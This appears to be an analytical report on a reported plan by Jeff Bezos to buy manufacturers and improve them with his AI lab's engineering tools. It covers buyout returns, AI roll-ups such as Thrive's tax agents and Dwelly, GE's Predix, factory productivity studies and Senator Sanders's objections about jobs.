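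A company in trouble is cheap because buyers often price a business as a multiple of its yearly operating profit, and the profit and the multiple can both fall. Operating profit here means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). The last two are accounting charges for the aging of long-lived assets such as machines. Suppose a company's operating profit has dropped from $120 million to $90 million. Buyers who would pay ten times profit for a steady business might pay six times for a shrinking one, or $540 million. If the lab's tools restored both the old profit and the old multiple, the company would be worth $1.2 billion. If profit instead fell to $60 million, the company would be worth $360 million, still at six times profit. A buyer who had borrowed half the purchase price would then have $90 million left of the $270 million they had put in.

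The tools could help a company that is losing customers to a competitor with better-designed valves, but they would do little for one whose valves fit an engine that nobody wants anymore.

A healthy company would cost the full $1.2 billion. Its owners either don't expect AI to hurt them or think they can cope, and a buyer who expects the industry to suffer is betting that they're wrong. Paying full price then makes sense only if the company will get the tools before its competitors do, or if it owns something they can't copy quickly, such as an approved factory or a long contract.

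Bezos could wait for the lab's software to hurt some companies and then buy them cheaply, as Wilkins's summary suggests. That would take years, because the lab would first have to sell its tools widely enough to change an industry.

### One buyout in numbers

A hypothetical firm has $1 billion in yearly sales and a 12 percent operating margin, so its operating profit is $120 million. The vehicle pays ten times that profit, or $1.2 billion, for the firm. It borrows $600 million and raises the other $600 million as equity from its investors.

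Over five years, the lab's tools raise the margin to 16 percent. Profit is then $160 million, and at the same multiple of ten the firm is worth $1.6 billion. Repaying the debt leaves $1 billion for the investors. The yearly return, r, is

r = (final equity ÷ equity invested)^(1/5) − 1

which comes to 10.8 percent.

That assumes the improvement costs nothing. If the investors also put in $150 million for sensors, machines and trial production, they invest $750 million in total and end up with $1 billion, so the return falls to 5.9 percent a year. If they spend that money but the margin stays at 12 percent, their equity is worth $600 million, and they lose about 4.4 percent a year.

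| What happens | Equity invested | Final equity | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin reaches 16 percent, no retooling cost | $600 million | $1,000 million | 10.8% |
| Margin reaches 16 percent after $150 million of retooling | $750 million | $1,000 million | 5.9% |
| As above, with no borrowing | $1,350 million | $1,600 million | 3.5% |
| Retooling works, but the gain takes ten years | $750 million | $1,000 million | 2.9% |
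| Retooling works, but the firm sells for eight times profit | $750 million | $680 million | −1.9% |
| Retooling fails and the margin stays at 12 percent | $750 million | $600 million | −4.4% |

These figures assume that sales and debt stay constant, that investors receive no payouts and that all the retooling money is spent at the start. Leaving out payouts somewhat understates the returns. At 8 percent interest, the firm would pay lenders $48 million a year. If it also spent $40 million replacing worn equipment and $8 million on tax, it would have $24 million left, or $120 million over five years. Adding that to the final equity would raise the 5.9 percent return to 8.4 percent and shrink the 4.4 percent loss to 0.8 percent. A fund's fees would offset some of this improvement.

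After retooling, the firm needs an operating profit of $135 million, a margin of 13.5 percent, just to return the investors' $750 million. Many buyout investors would want a return of at least 15 percent a year for this kind of risk. For them to earn that without payouts, the firm would have to raise its margin to about 21 percent, which is a lot to expect from design software.

At $750 million of equity each, $100 billion would buy about 133 such firms, and lenders would have to provide another $80 billion. If the retooling failed everywhere but every firm stayed as profitable as when the vehicle bought it, the investors would lose the $20 billion they had spent on retooling.

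### Whether faster design helps a parts maker

In their interview with Hoffman, Bezos and Bajaj repeatedly said that automating the slow work of refining prototypes raises productivity. But many industrial firms do little designing or prototyping of their own, because they make parts from drawings their customers supply. The lab's tools may also help on the factory floor, since Bajaj told CNBC that the lab treats everything from design to manufacturing as one AI problem.

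Suppose a parts maker with $1 billion in sales spends $20 million a year on engineers, who plan the machining and design molds and clamps. It loses another $40 million a year to scrap and rework. If the lab's tools halved both costs, which would be an excellent result, the firm would save $30 million a year. But its customers may be large manufacturers that know its costs and expect regular price cuts. If they took half of the savings through lower prices, the firm's profit would rise by $15 million to $135 million, and the vehicle's investors would only get their money back.

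Better design tools could even hurt such a firm. An engine maker might use them to design a part that needs less metal, or to merge several parts into one. GE, for example, combined about 20 parts of a fuel nozzle tip for its LEAP jet engine into a single 3D-printed piece. A supplier that made only those parts would have lost the work.

The tools are much better suited to a firm that designs its own products. If it spends 8 percent of its sales on engineering, halving that cost would save $40 million a year, enough on its own to raise its margin from 12 to 16 percent. Most of the saving would come from employing fewer engineers.

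Bezos prefers to talk about the alternative, in which engineers use the time they save to develop more products. The engineering budget then stays the same, so the extra profit has to come from higher sales. At a constant 12 percent margin, the firm would have to sell a third more to reach the same $160 million profit, and it would need extra machines and stock.

New products might still be the bigger opportunity. Hoffman cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that most of AI's contribution to economic growth by 2030 will come from people buying more goods, rather than from higher productivity. That estimate covers the whole economy, so it can't be used to predict one firm's sales. But if new products do offer more, the vehicle should buy companies with their own products and customers, and pay much less for companies that manufacture other companies' designs.

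### Owning the company or selling it software

Prometheus could sell its tools to these companies without the vehicle buying them. Sacra argues that an owner can keep the whole gain, while a software seller has to share it with the customer. If the tools add $40 million a year to a firm's profit, the lab might be able to charge $10 million for them, while an owner would get the full $40 million.

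But the owner has to invest $750 million first. The lab could sell the software to all 133 firms without buying them, which would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, and then sell to thousands more. Bajaj told CNBC that the physical economy is worth $70 trillion, about 60 percent of world GDP. The 133 firms would have combined sales of $133 billion, or about 0.2 percent of that $70 trillion. Sales and GDP measure different things, but almost all of the lab's possible customers would be companies the vehicle doesn't own.

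Competition could also erase the owner's gain. After raising its margin to 16 percent, the firm in the example has yearly costs of $840 million. If its competitors get similar tools and prices fall by 4 percent, its sales drop to $960 million and its profit returns to $120 million. A firm without the tools would still have costs of $880 million and earn only $80 million. So every company in the industry might need the software to survive, and the savings would go to customers.

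Bezos expects something like this for the economy as a whole. When CNBC asked him whether people would share in the rewards of higher productivity, he said that inventions such as the plow "can't help but be shared that way." He meant to reassure the public, but investors in the vehicle have less reason to be reassured, because profits that spread throughout society do not stay with the owner of, for example, a valve company.

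The lab could protect a firm it owns by refusing to sell its technology to the firm's competitors. Under the same assumptions, the firm would keep its extra $40 million a year, and the lab would give up $10 million for each competitor it turned away. If more than four competitors wanted to buy, refusing would cost more than it earned. Bezos has said that Prometheus must work with thousands of outside companies, which makes long periods of exclusive use unlikely.

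Speed is a better argument for ownership. Sacra notes that aerospace and car companies take a long time to choose and test new software, and may use it for advice but not let it change a design or a machine setting. An owner can overrule cautious managers. But buying a company can take a year, while an outside engineering team could start a trial within weeks.

Owning a company also puts more money at risk than selling it software if the tools make a mistake. 宇航猿 points out that an industrial model's errors could burst a valve under pressure, ruin a batch of chips or destroy a rocket on the launch pad. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. If a faulty valve led to a $100 million recall, a software seller might owe $10 million, while the valve maker's owner could bear most of the rest. In the example, the vehicle hopes to gain $250 million from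 the firm over five years, so one such recall could use up 40 percent of the gain.

The small stakes that Bezos described in November would be a compromise. The vehicle could buy a tenth of the example firm's equity for $60 million, excluding any premium or retooling costs. The lab could still charge for its software. The vehicle would get a tenth of the gain, and the other shareholders would bear nine-tenths of the cost of retooling. The vehicle could not force the firm to use the tools, but a firm that had chosen them would probably need less persuading.

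For most industries, selling the software and taking small stakes looks better than buying whole companies. Full ownership is easier to justify for a few firms where the lab needs to prove that its tools work, especially if nobody else will let it test them.

### Sellers, competitors and regulators

The press has reported the plan widely, so owners Bezos approaches may ask for higher prices. If the seller in the example insisted on 12 times profit and the vehicle still borrowed $600 million, the investors would have to put in $990 million, including retooling. They would still end up with the same $1 billion, so nearly all of the gain would have gone to the seller.

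A seller can demand that much only if he has a good alternative to selling to Bezos. Bidders who don't control the lab's software might still offer ten times profit, in which case Bezos would need to pay only slightly more. He could also threaten to build a competitor from scratch, an option Hoffman reported. But the more freely the lab sells its tools, the weaker his position becomes, because an owner who can get the same software for $10 million a year can keep the company and most of the improvement.

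Competitors of an owned company may refuse to use the lab's tools. Bezos faced this problem at Amazon. Netflix has long used Amazon's cloud computing service while competing with Amazon's video business, but in 2017 Walmart was reportedly telling some of its technology suppliers not to use the service. A good enough product can win over some competitors. Prometheus could reassure them by installing its software on their own computers so their designs stay on site, but they might still worry that the owned company would get new features first.

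The vehicle's staff would also need to be kept from seeing the lab's customer files. If an engine maker uploaded a design and the lab's staff learned that the engine had a serious fault, the vehicle could break insider trading law by then selling its shares in that company. Strictly separating the two staffs would reduce this risk, but the same two men are expected to run both organizations.

Certification can delay the gain for years in aviation and medicine. In the example, achieving the gain in ten years instead of five cuts the return from 5.9 to 2.9 percent a year. The vehicle could avoid some of this delay by starting with changes that need no outside approval, such as preparing price quotes faster or designing better molds for new products. It could also buy makers of ordinary industrial equipment, which faces fewer checks than jet engines, though these companies would be a poor match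 for the defense and aerospace targets the Journal reported.

Competition law would matter if the vehicle bought a maker of large rocket engines. Bezos's Blue Origin builds such engines for its own rockets and sells them to another launch company, United Launch Alliance, so the purchase would put two competing suppliers under Bezos's control. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying the engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, partly because Lockheed could have cut off its rivals' supply, and Lockheed abandoned the deal. There are no reports that Bezos is pursuing an engine maker.

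### The price between the lab and the vehicle

A small increase in what the owned companies pay for software would cost the vehicle's investors a lot. Suppose the 16 percent margin in the example already allows for a fair fee. If the lab charged $10 million a year more, the firm's profit would fall to $150 million and its value to $1.5 billion. The vehicle's return would drop from 5.9 to 3.7 percent a year.

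Overcharging the factory could raise the combined value of the lab and the factory, because investors value software companies more highly than factories. If the factory were valued at ten times its profit, the extra $10 million a year would lower its value by $100 million. If investors valued the lab at 20 times its revenue, the same $10 million would raise the lab's value by $200 million. Anyone who owned equal shares of both would gain on paper, even though the factory's valves had become no cheaper or better. Sacra warns more generally that the lab's venture-style valuation may not fit the slow returns of industrial companies.

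Sales to owned companies would be weak evidence that the lab's tools are worth their price, because those companies may not be free to refuse them. The lab's investors should ask how much of its revenue comes from independent customers.

Bezos told CNBC that any dealings between Prometheus and Amazon would be at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated companies would accept. The vehicle's investors could insist on the same rule for its companies' dealings with the lab. The rule works fairly well for Amazon's computing power, which has many buyers and a known price. The lab's software has neither yet, so somebody would have to estimate a fair fee, and the owned companies would need directors independent of the lab to negotiate it. Once outside companies start paying, the vehicle could ask for the lowest price any similar customer gets.

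Another solution is for investors to own the same percentage of the lab as of the vehicle, which would give them much less reason to argue over the fee. JPMorgan might come close to this if it also backed the vehicle. ADIA has no reported stake in the lab, so it would have the most to lose from a high fee.

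## What similar buyers and studies of factories have found

Since about 2022, American venture capital firms have been buying ordinary service companies, such as accounting practices and call centers, and adding AI to them. Investors call this an AI roll-up, after the term for a company that grows by buying many small firms in the same trade. General Catalyst and Thrive Capital, the two firms the February article compared with Bezos's plan, have both released some results.

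### General Catalyst

General Catalyst backs founders who write AI software for one trade, then gives them money to buy firms in that trade. According to its *Announcing Fund XII*, $1.5 billion of the roughly $8 billion it had just raised was for its Creation strategy, which includes these buyers. Renbarger (2025), in *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm*, counted at least ten of them, including Eudia in legal services, Titan in IT support and Long Lake in homeowners' association management.

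General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) describes plans to double the firms' profit margins, often to 30 or 40 percent, and to raise their annual growth to 10 to 20 percent, partly through further purchases. It also reports early results. Long Lake had bought 18 businesses, and its staff who managed homeowners' associations had become 25 to 30 percent more productive. Crescendo, which automates customer service, had bought the call center company PartnerHero and was introducing its AI to PartnerHero's 200 customers, "taking gross margins to 60-65% or more". Dwelly had bought six British rental agencies and doubled operating margins at those where its technology was fully in place.

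Only the Dwelly result concerns operating profit. Crescendo's gross margin leaves out overheads such as sales staff and software developers, so a company with a 60 percent gross margin can still lose money. General Catalyst did not give Dwelly's margins before and after, or the number of agencies it counted. Doubling a margin from 5 to 10 percent is much less impressive than doubling it from 15 to 30. An agency where the technology was causing trouble would probably not count as finished, so the figure may leave out the worst cases.

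Dwelly has grown quickly since then. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) reported in August that it had raised $263 million since February and managed more than 15,000 properties. Dwelly says one manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026) reports that General Catalyst also led a $225 million round for Beacon, which buys about one small software company a week. On 1 December, Tech.eu's *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology businesses* (2026) reported that General Catalyst had led a financing for Aries Global, which also buys technology businesses.

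By far the largest deal is Long Lake's purchase of American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which arranges business trips for companies. Long Lake agreed in May 2026 to pay about $6.3 billion. Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026) reported that the price per share was 60 percent above the last closing price, well above the usual premium for a listed company. TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* reported on 1 October that the deal had closed. Long Lake paid with loans and money from its existing investors and Koch Equity Development, part of the industrial group Koch. It plans to place its AI engineers inside Amex GBT's teams.

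Amex GBT could become the best test of the idea because, as a listed company, it had to publish its accounts. It earned a net profit of $111 million on revenue of $2.7 billion in 2025, according to Centre for Aviation's *Long Lake to acquire American Express Global Business Travel* (2026), so Long Lake paid about 57 times yearly net profit. But 2025 is an imperfect baseline. Amex GBT bought a competitor, CWT, that September, so its revenue includes CWT's sales for only four months of 2025 but all of 2026, and would rise even if the AI had no effect. Long Lake has also taken the company private and may choose not to publish comparable accounts.

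### Thrive Holdings and its tax returns

Thrive Capital is Joshua Kushner's venture capital firm and an investor in OpenAI. In 2025 it set up a separate company, Thrive Holdings, to buy service businesses. Thrive Holdings started with about $1 billion from Thrive Capital's own investors. In August 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from outsiders at a $12 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). SoftBank, D1 Capital Partners and Altimeter Capital led the round. By then Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses. Over 50 were accounting firms in a group called Current, and about 20 were IT support companies in a group called Shield.

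Bloomberg's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026) reported in February that Thrive Holdings was investing $100 million in Shield. Shield said on Business Wire that its annual revenue was over $100 million in 2025, when it worked with nine companies. It later said its tools had made help desks resolve problems 36 times faster. Dina points out that nobody has audited Thrive's performance figures or published the baselines behind them. If the old average resolution time included tickets that sat in a queue all weekend, an automatic reply could produce a 36-fold improvement without saving the technicians much work.

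The tax work is much better documented. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place researchers and engineers inside Thrive's companies (OpenAI, 2025). *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system they built for Crete, a group of more than 30 accounting firms. They work for OpenAI and Thrive Holdings, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they explain how it works in some detail.

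An accountant uploads a client's documents, and the software drafts the tax return. The accountant corrects the draft and files it. The software compares the draft with the filed return and groups similar corrections. If accountants keep filling in the number of days a house was rented out, for example, the software turns those cases into a test. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, looks for the cause, changes the program and runs the test again. Engineers review the change before anyone uses it.

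In one tax season the system processed 7,000 returns and saved accountants about a third of their preparation time. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that accountants could handle about 50 percent more returns, but this is largely the same result, since someone who needs two-thirds of the time per return can do one and a half times as many. At launch, only a quarter of the returns had at least 75 percent of their fields right. Within six weeks 86 percent did, which still left about one return in seven with more than a quarter of its fields wrong or missing. The reported accuracy of "up to 97%" is a best result, not an average.

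Crete and Current are probably the same group or have merged, although PYMNTS treats them as separate companies. Thrive's figures for Current describe the same number of returns as Crete's pilot and a very similar time saving, so counting both would probably count one pilot twice.

| Buyer | Backer | Firms bought | Reported change | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwelly | General Catalyst | 6 by August 2025 | operating margins doubled where fully installed; 300 homes per manager, up from 100 | General Catalyst and Dwelly |
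| Crescendo | General Catalyst | PartnerHero | gross margins of 60–65 percent or more | General Catalyst |
| Long Lake | General Catalyst, Thrive and others | 18 by August 2025, then Amex GBT | staff 25–30 percent more productive in one line of business | General Catalyst |
| Current, or Crete | Thrive Holdings | over 50 by August 2026 | a third less time to prepare a tax return | Thrive Holdings and OpenAI |
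| Shield | Thrive Holdings | about 20 by August 2026 | help desks 36 times faster | Shield |

The buyers or their backers supplied every result in the table, and none of them named a firm that had done badly. In August 2025, General Catalyst described five of the roughly ten companies it was helping to build. General Catalyst and Thrive are also not fully independent of each other, because TourMaG lists Thrive among Long Lake's backers. In December 2025, Renbarger, who is independent, thought it was too early to judge the results. Several investors had told her that Crete and Long Lake were gaining traction, but they gave no details.

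The $12 billion valuation of Thrive Holdings is also weak evidence, because it mostly reflects profits that investors expect later. Crete's revenue was more than $300 million and Shield's more than $100 million. If the valuation includes the $2 billion of new cash, investors valued everything else at about 25 times those two firms' combined revenue. Thrive has bought more firms since, so the true multiple is lower, but buyers have typically paid about one year's revenue for this kind of business.

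### The critics' case

*‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies* (Benaich and Mrkšić, 2025) describes a strategy of buying service firms with operating margins of 10 to 15 percent, raising the margins to 40 percent with AI, and selling the firms at the much higher multiples that investors pay for software companies. Benaich and Mrkšić expect the strategy to fail. Their main example is Concentrix, a large call center company that had installed its generative AI products at more than 1,000 customers by mid-2025 but still had an operating margin of about 10 percent.

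Mrkšić runs PolyAI, which sells AI to call centers and would prefer to keep them as customers. But in 2019 PolyAI spent six months considering whether to buy some, visited more than ten and decided against it. One reason was that a call center's clients control the software and have to approve changes. Another was that many clients pay by the hour, so automation reduces the call center's revenue. Contracts had also become shorter, often three years or less, which left little time to earn back the cost of new software.

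Concentrix's experience is a fair warning, but it doesn't fully test General Catalyst's approach, because Concentrix is an old company adding AI to its existing business, whereas General Catalyst puts the software's developers in charge. Benaich and Mrkšić also accept that private equity owners have successfully pushed some health care and financial firms to use AI. They think AI roll-ups may make money, but not as much as venture capitalists want. Renbarger likewise says they might return two or three times the investment, rather than the ten times that venture funds usually aim for. That might satisfy Bezos's investors, since doubling their money in five years would be a return of almost 15 percent a year.

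### Why an accounting firm is a poor guide to a foundry

An accounting firm's product is information, so new software can change it quickly, but a foundry may need new furnaces and sensors before software can control its equipment. Thrive can also learn faster, because its accountants corrected 7,000 drafts in one season. A foundry that makes 200 jet engine brackets a year would need 35 years to produce as many examples.

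Mistakes also do more damage in a factory. An accountant can correct a wrong number before filing, and a client can usually amend a return afterward. A cracked bracket is scrap, and one that cracks in flight could kill people, so aircraft manufacturers approve a supplier's process in advance. Chipmakers are just as cautious because a chip spends weeks or months going through hundreds of steps, and an engineer who changes one setting may wait that long to find out whether it ruined anything. To avoid such surprises, Intel for years had new plants copy the equipment and settings of its existing ones as exactly as possible.

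Long contracts could help Bezos keep more of the savings. A call center on a three-year contract may have to pass its savings on to customers at the next renewal, while a parts maker with a fixed price for ten years could keep them for longer. But many aerospace contracts require the supplier to lower its prices every year, and a fixed price can reduce the supplier's profit if metal prices rise.

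A factory also depends on suppliers the acquisition vehicle wouldn't own, whereas an accountant mostly waits for clients to send their documents. Suppose a valve maker takes 12 weeks to design and machine a new valve but waits 40 weeks for a special forging. If AI cut the 12 weeks to 2, the customer's wait would fall only from 52 weeks to 42.

The engineering and architecture firms on the April list are much more like the accounting firms. They work on computers and their senior staff routinely correct drafts, so the vehicle could probably copy Thrive's method of learning from corrections. Renbarger reports that Lightspeed, another venture capital firm, has already backed roll-ups in engineering services. AI could also prepare price quotes or purchase orders in the offices of the chipmakers and aerospace companies on the Journal's list, but that would fall far short of the lab's promise of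 engines in a tenth of the time.

### SoftBank's Vision Fund

SoftBank, which helped lead Thrive Holdings' last round, has already run a fund of the size Bezos reportedly wants. The Japanese technology group launched its first Vision Fund in 2017 and eventually raised $98.6 billion for it. SoftBank provided about a third, and most of the rest came from PIF and Mubadala. Apple and Qualcomm were among the smaller investors.

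The two Gulf funds took less risk than SoftBank. Roughly three-fifths of their money went into preferred units, which paid them 7 percent a year before SoftBank received any profit. If they asked Bezos for the same terms, ordinary factories might not earn enough to pay them. Even after a successful retooling, the hypothetical firm in the earlier buyout calculation returned only 5.9 percent a year.

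The fund mostly bought minority stakes in technology companies, such as Uber, DoorDash and the office rental company WeWork. It committed most of its money within about three years, and competitors complained that its huge investments were driving up prices. It lost about $18 billion in the year to March 2020, made very large gains when technology shares soared, then lost much of those gains when shares fell. By 2025, SoftBank had reported a total gain of roughly $20 billion on about $90 billion invested, which is disappointing because American technology shares rose several times over during the fund's eight years.

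The fund's record shows that Gulf investors have been willing to back a single manager on this scale. It is much weaker evidence about whether Bezos would succeed, because SoftBank rarely controlled the companies it invested in and didn't try to rebuild them with its own technology.

One of its investments closely resembled Bezos's plan, though. Katerra, a California start-up, wanted to make construction as efficient as electronics manufacturing by designing buildings with its own software and making their parts in its own factories. The Vision Fund led an $865 million investment in it in January 2018. Katerra bought two architecture firms and several building contractors that year, and it opened a large timber factory in Washington State in 2019. It had trouble combining these businesses, and many of its projects ran late or over budget. The pandemic then disrupted its building sites. Katerra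 filed for bankruptcy in June 2021, after raising about $2 billion, most of it from SoftBank.

Katerra's main problem was that it tried to change design, manufacturing and construction at the same time, in businesses it had only just bought. This hurt it more than its software did, though that software was far less capable than today's AI.

### General Electric and Predix

General Electric (GE) already had much of what Bezos would be buying. It owned hundreds of factories, designed its own jet engines and turbines, and collected data from thousands of machines in use. In 2011 it opened a software center near San Francisco, which built a system called Predix. Predix ran programs that checked sensor measurements from machines for signs of trouble, such as a turbine bearing getting hotter each week. GE used it in its own factories and sold it to other companies. Jeff Immelt, then chief executive,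 wanted GE to be one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020.

GE spent billions of dollars on this and fell far short of its goal. It started building its own data centers for Predix, then gave up competing with Amazon and Microsoft and moved the software to their data centers. In 2017 it stopped work on new features for two months to fix technical problems. Immelt left that year, and his successor cut the budget. In December 2018 GE announced plans to put its industrial software into a separate company with about $1.2 billion in yearly revenue, but it never completed the separation. Part of the business went to GE Vernova, the energy company GE later spun off. In 2025 GE Vernova agreed to sell Proficy, a set of programs for running factories, to the investment firm TPG for $600 million.

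One cause was GE's attempt to serve every industry with one system. Data that predicts jet engine failures is no use for a hospital scanner or a locomotive, so GE's programmers had to do a lot of custom work for each customer. Prometheus will have the same problem if its general model doesn't work.

GE's own divisions were also the software unit's biggest customers. They paid it for projects that met their immediate needs, and these payments counted toward its sales targets, so the unit could look successful while producing little that outsiders wanted. Outside manufacturers used machines from many suppliers and had reason to worry about giving GE their data. Bezos's lab could likewise look successful by selling to a company his vehicle owns, even if few outsiders want its products.

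The project had some success inside GE, which reported saving hundreds of millions of dollars a year by using digital tools in its own operations. No outsider checked how much of that came from Predix. If the figure is roughly right, GE found it easier to improve factories it owned than to turn the software into a product. This favors buying companies over selling them tools, although the arithmetic of software fees favors selling tools.

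Siemens, GE's German rival, did better by buying software that many manufacturers already used. In 2007 it paid $3.5 billion for UGS, an American maker of CAD software, and kept selling the software widely, including to companies that competed with its other divisions. So manufacturers will buy design software from a company that owns one of their competitors if the software is good enough and they already depend on it. Prometheus would be selling a new product, so it would first have to get manufacturers to depend on it.

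### The productivity J-curve

When a company adopts a major new technology, its productivity often falls at first, while staff learn the system and managers reorganize the work, and rises later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because it looks like a J on a chart.

Kristina McElheran, an economist at the University of Toronto, looked for this pattern in American factories with Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), they used confidential Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They compared factories that used AI in production, for example to inspect parts with cameras, to similar factories that did not.

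Factories that adopted AI were about 1.3 percentage points less productive in the short run. A drop in output can reduce profit by a much larger percentage, because profit is a small part of sales. If a firm with a 12 percent operating margin produced 1.3 percent less while its costs stayed the same, it would lose about 11 percent of its profit.

The simple comparison probably makes AI look better than it was, because companies that expect to benefit from it are more likely to adopt it. When McElheran and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated loss grew to around 60 percentage points. A typical factory could not survive a loss that large, so the estimate makes little sense as a forecast for the companies Bezos might buy. Corrections of this kind are often imprecise and can depend heavily on a small group of unusual factories, so the finding of a loss is more believable than the estimate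 of its size.

Among factories that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than those that had not. This comparison leaves out any factory that spent heavily on AI and then closed.

Older companies lost the most. About a third of their loss came from abandoning good management habits, such as setting production targets and tracking results. Companies that were pursuing growth did better, as did factories whose parent company used AI elsewhere. The last result is encouraging for Bezos because it suggests that factories with the same owner can learn from each other. But customers' limits on sharing data could make this harder for the vehicle's companies.

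In *The Power of Prediction* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and McElheran studied more than 30,000 factories and found that those using data to predict things such as demand and machine failures were more productive. The gains appeared only in factories that also had plenty of computer equipment, educated workers or a production line designed for a steady flow of work. Old plants without digital monitoring are therefore the least likely to benefit quickly, though they might be cheap to buy.

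A newer European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) by Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues, found better results. It examined more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States, and estimated that AI had raised output per worker at the European companies by 4 percent on average, with no sign of an early loss. Because good companies tend to adopt AI, the researchers isolated its effect by measuring each European company's exposure to AI by how widely similar American companies had adopted it.

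Both results may be right. The European data is more recent and covers many kinds of business, including offices where staff can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. McElheran and colleagues studied AI in production, where a change can interrupt the work of a whole factory. Output per worker also rises when a company buys better machines, even if they cost more than they bring in. The European gains were larger at medium-sized and large companies and at those that spent more on software, data and training, which fits the American finding that companies need to make other investments to benefit from AI.

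Neither study covers anything like the lab's tools. The American data ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and mostly concerns running factories rather than designing new products. AI has since become far more capable, which could make the later gains much larger. It is less clear that the early loss would shrink, because much of it comes from reorganizing people and machines.

An early loss is another reason to prefer a holding company to a buyout fund, which might sell a factory just as it recovered. The holding company would still have to limit its borrowing so that lenders didn't lose patience before the factory recovered.

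### Which parts of the plan have evidence behind them

The best-supported claim is that an owner can introduce AI into a company and learn from the people who use it. Thrive did this at its accounting firms, and GE appears to have saved money in its own factories. Studies of factories also support the idea that AI can eventually make some plants more productive, especially well-equipped ones whose owner can wait for the gains.

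It is still unclear whether that raises the owner's profits. The best published figure is Dwelly's doubled margins, but it comes from an investor and covers an unknown number of rental agencies. Amex GBT could provide better evidence within a few years if Long Lake publishes its accounts.

No one has yet tested the two steps that distinguish Bezos's plan. A general engineering model would have to improve products at a company he owns, and data from that company would have to make the model more useful at the next one. GE and Katerra tried something similar with weaker technology, and their results were discouraging. A trial at two or three foundries of the same kind, with a few others left unchanged for comparison, would test both steps at a small fraction of the cost of a $100 billion plan.

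## Jobs and the political response

On 23 March 2026, four days after the Journal reported the $100 billion target, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont requested a public hearing on the plan. Sanders (2026) wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The letter describes a plan to buy factories all over America and replace the "millions of workers" in them with robots. Sanders wanted Bezos to explain why that was a good idea and to say whether the displaced workers would get severance pay, health coverage and a decent pension.

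Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, but it doesn't require severance pay. Any further support for workers would depend on the factories' new owner and, at unionized plants, on the contract.

There is no sign that the hearing took place. As the senior member of the committee's minority, Sanders can ask for a hearing, but Cassidy decides whether to hold one. In 2023, when Sanders was chairman, he got Howard Schultz of Starbucks to testify by threatening him with a subpoena. The committee had held a hearing on AI on 9 October 2025, five months before the letter, where the sociologist Juliet Schor argued for a 32-hour working week (*Statement by Juliet Schor*, 2025). In September 2026 Sanders organized his own briefing with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other experts (Common Dreams, *Sanders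 Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*, 2026).

### Robots, and the "millions" of workers

The press release accompanying the letter, *Sanders Calls on Bezos to Testify before Congress* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, attributes the claim about millions of workers and robots to "public reporting". The Journal had reported something milder, that a fund would buy manufacturers and use AI to speed up their automation. Faster automation could well eliminate jobs, but Sanders presented this possible result as the stated goal.

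"Millions" is also too high for the number of workers at the companies the vehicle could buy. Manufacturing employs about 8 percent of American nonfarm workers, according to Hoffman, or roughly 12.7 million people, and American factories sell about $550,000 of goods a year per worker. In the earlier buyout example, $100 billion plus loans bought 133 firms with combined sales of $133 billion. At the average rate, those firms would employ about 240,000 people. If they sold half as much per worker, they would employ just under 500,000.

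The technology could eliminate millions of jobs only if it spread to companies Bezos doesn't own. He wants thousands of customers, so it could spread that way even if he bought no factories.

The letter also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Cognizant that AI could disrupt 93 percent of American jobs and eliminate 30 percent. Such estimates usually start from the tasks in each job that AI could perform. They are a poor guide to layoffs because an employer may keep a worker and change their tasks.

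Bezos's statement that the lab has "nothing to do with robotics" doesn't refute Sanders, because it describes only the lab. The vehicle could buy a factory and fill it with robots from an established maker such as Fanuc or ABB. Bezos has seen this done at Amazon, which had more than a million warehouse robots by mid-2025. He and the Journal can both be right, because the lab's researchers would write design software for engineers, while managers at the vehicle's factories would decide how many machinists to employ.

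The two organizations may not be so separate, though. According to Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn't Worried About AI Taking Jobs*, the New York Times reported in June that Prometheus would control the $100 billion fund. If so, the lab would also be responsible for staffing at the factories, and a description of its software alone would leave out much of its effect on jobs.

### Amazon's job cuts

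Sanders's suspicion of Bezos goes back to Amazon. In his Fox News opinion article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders accuses Bezos of replacing 600,000 warehouse workers with robots and intending to do the same to factory workers. The number appears to come from internal Amazon documents that the New York Times described in October 2025. In those documents, it was the number of people Amazon could avoid hiring by 2033 while selling twice as many products, not the number of workers it would dismiss. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders challenges Bezos, Amazon on automation's job impacts* gives a related figure of 500,000 jobs that executives thought robots could replace over time. It also reports Amazon's position that automation is meant to assist workers and create jobs.

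When Amazon announced about 14,000 layoffs in October 2025, Sanders wrote to Bezos asking what help the workers would get, Common Dreams reported. The cuts were mostly to office jobs, which warehouse robots could not have done. 宇航猿 puts Amazon's cuts over the following year in the tens of thousands and contrasts them with Bezos's optimism about work.

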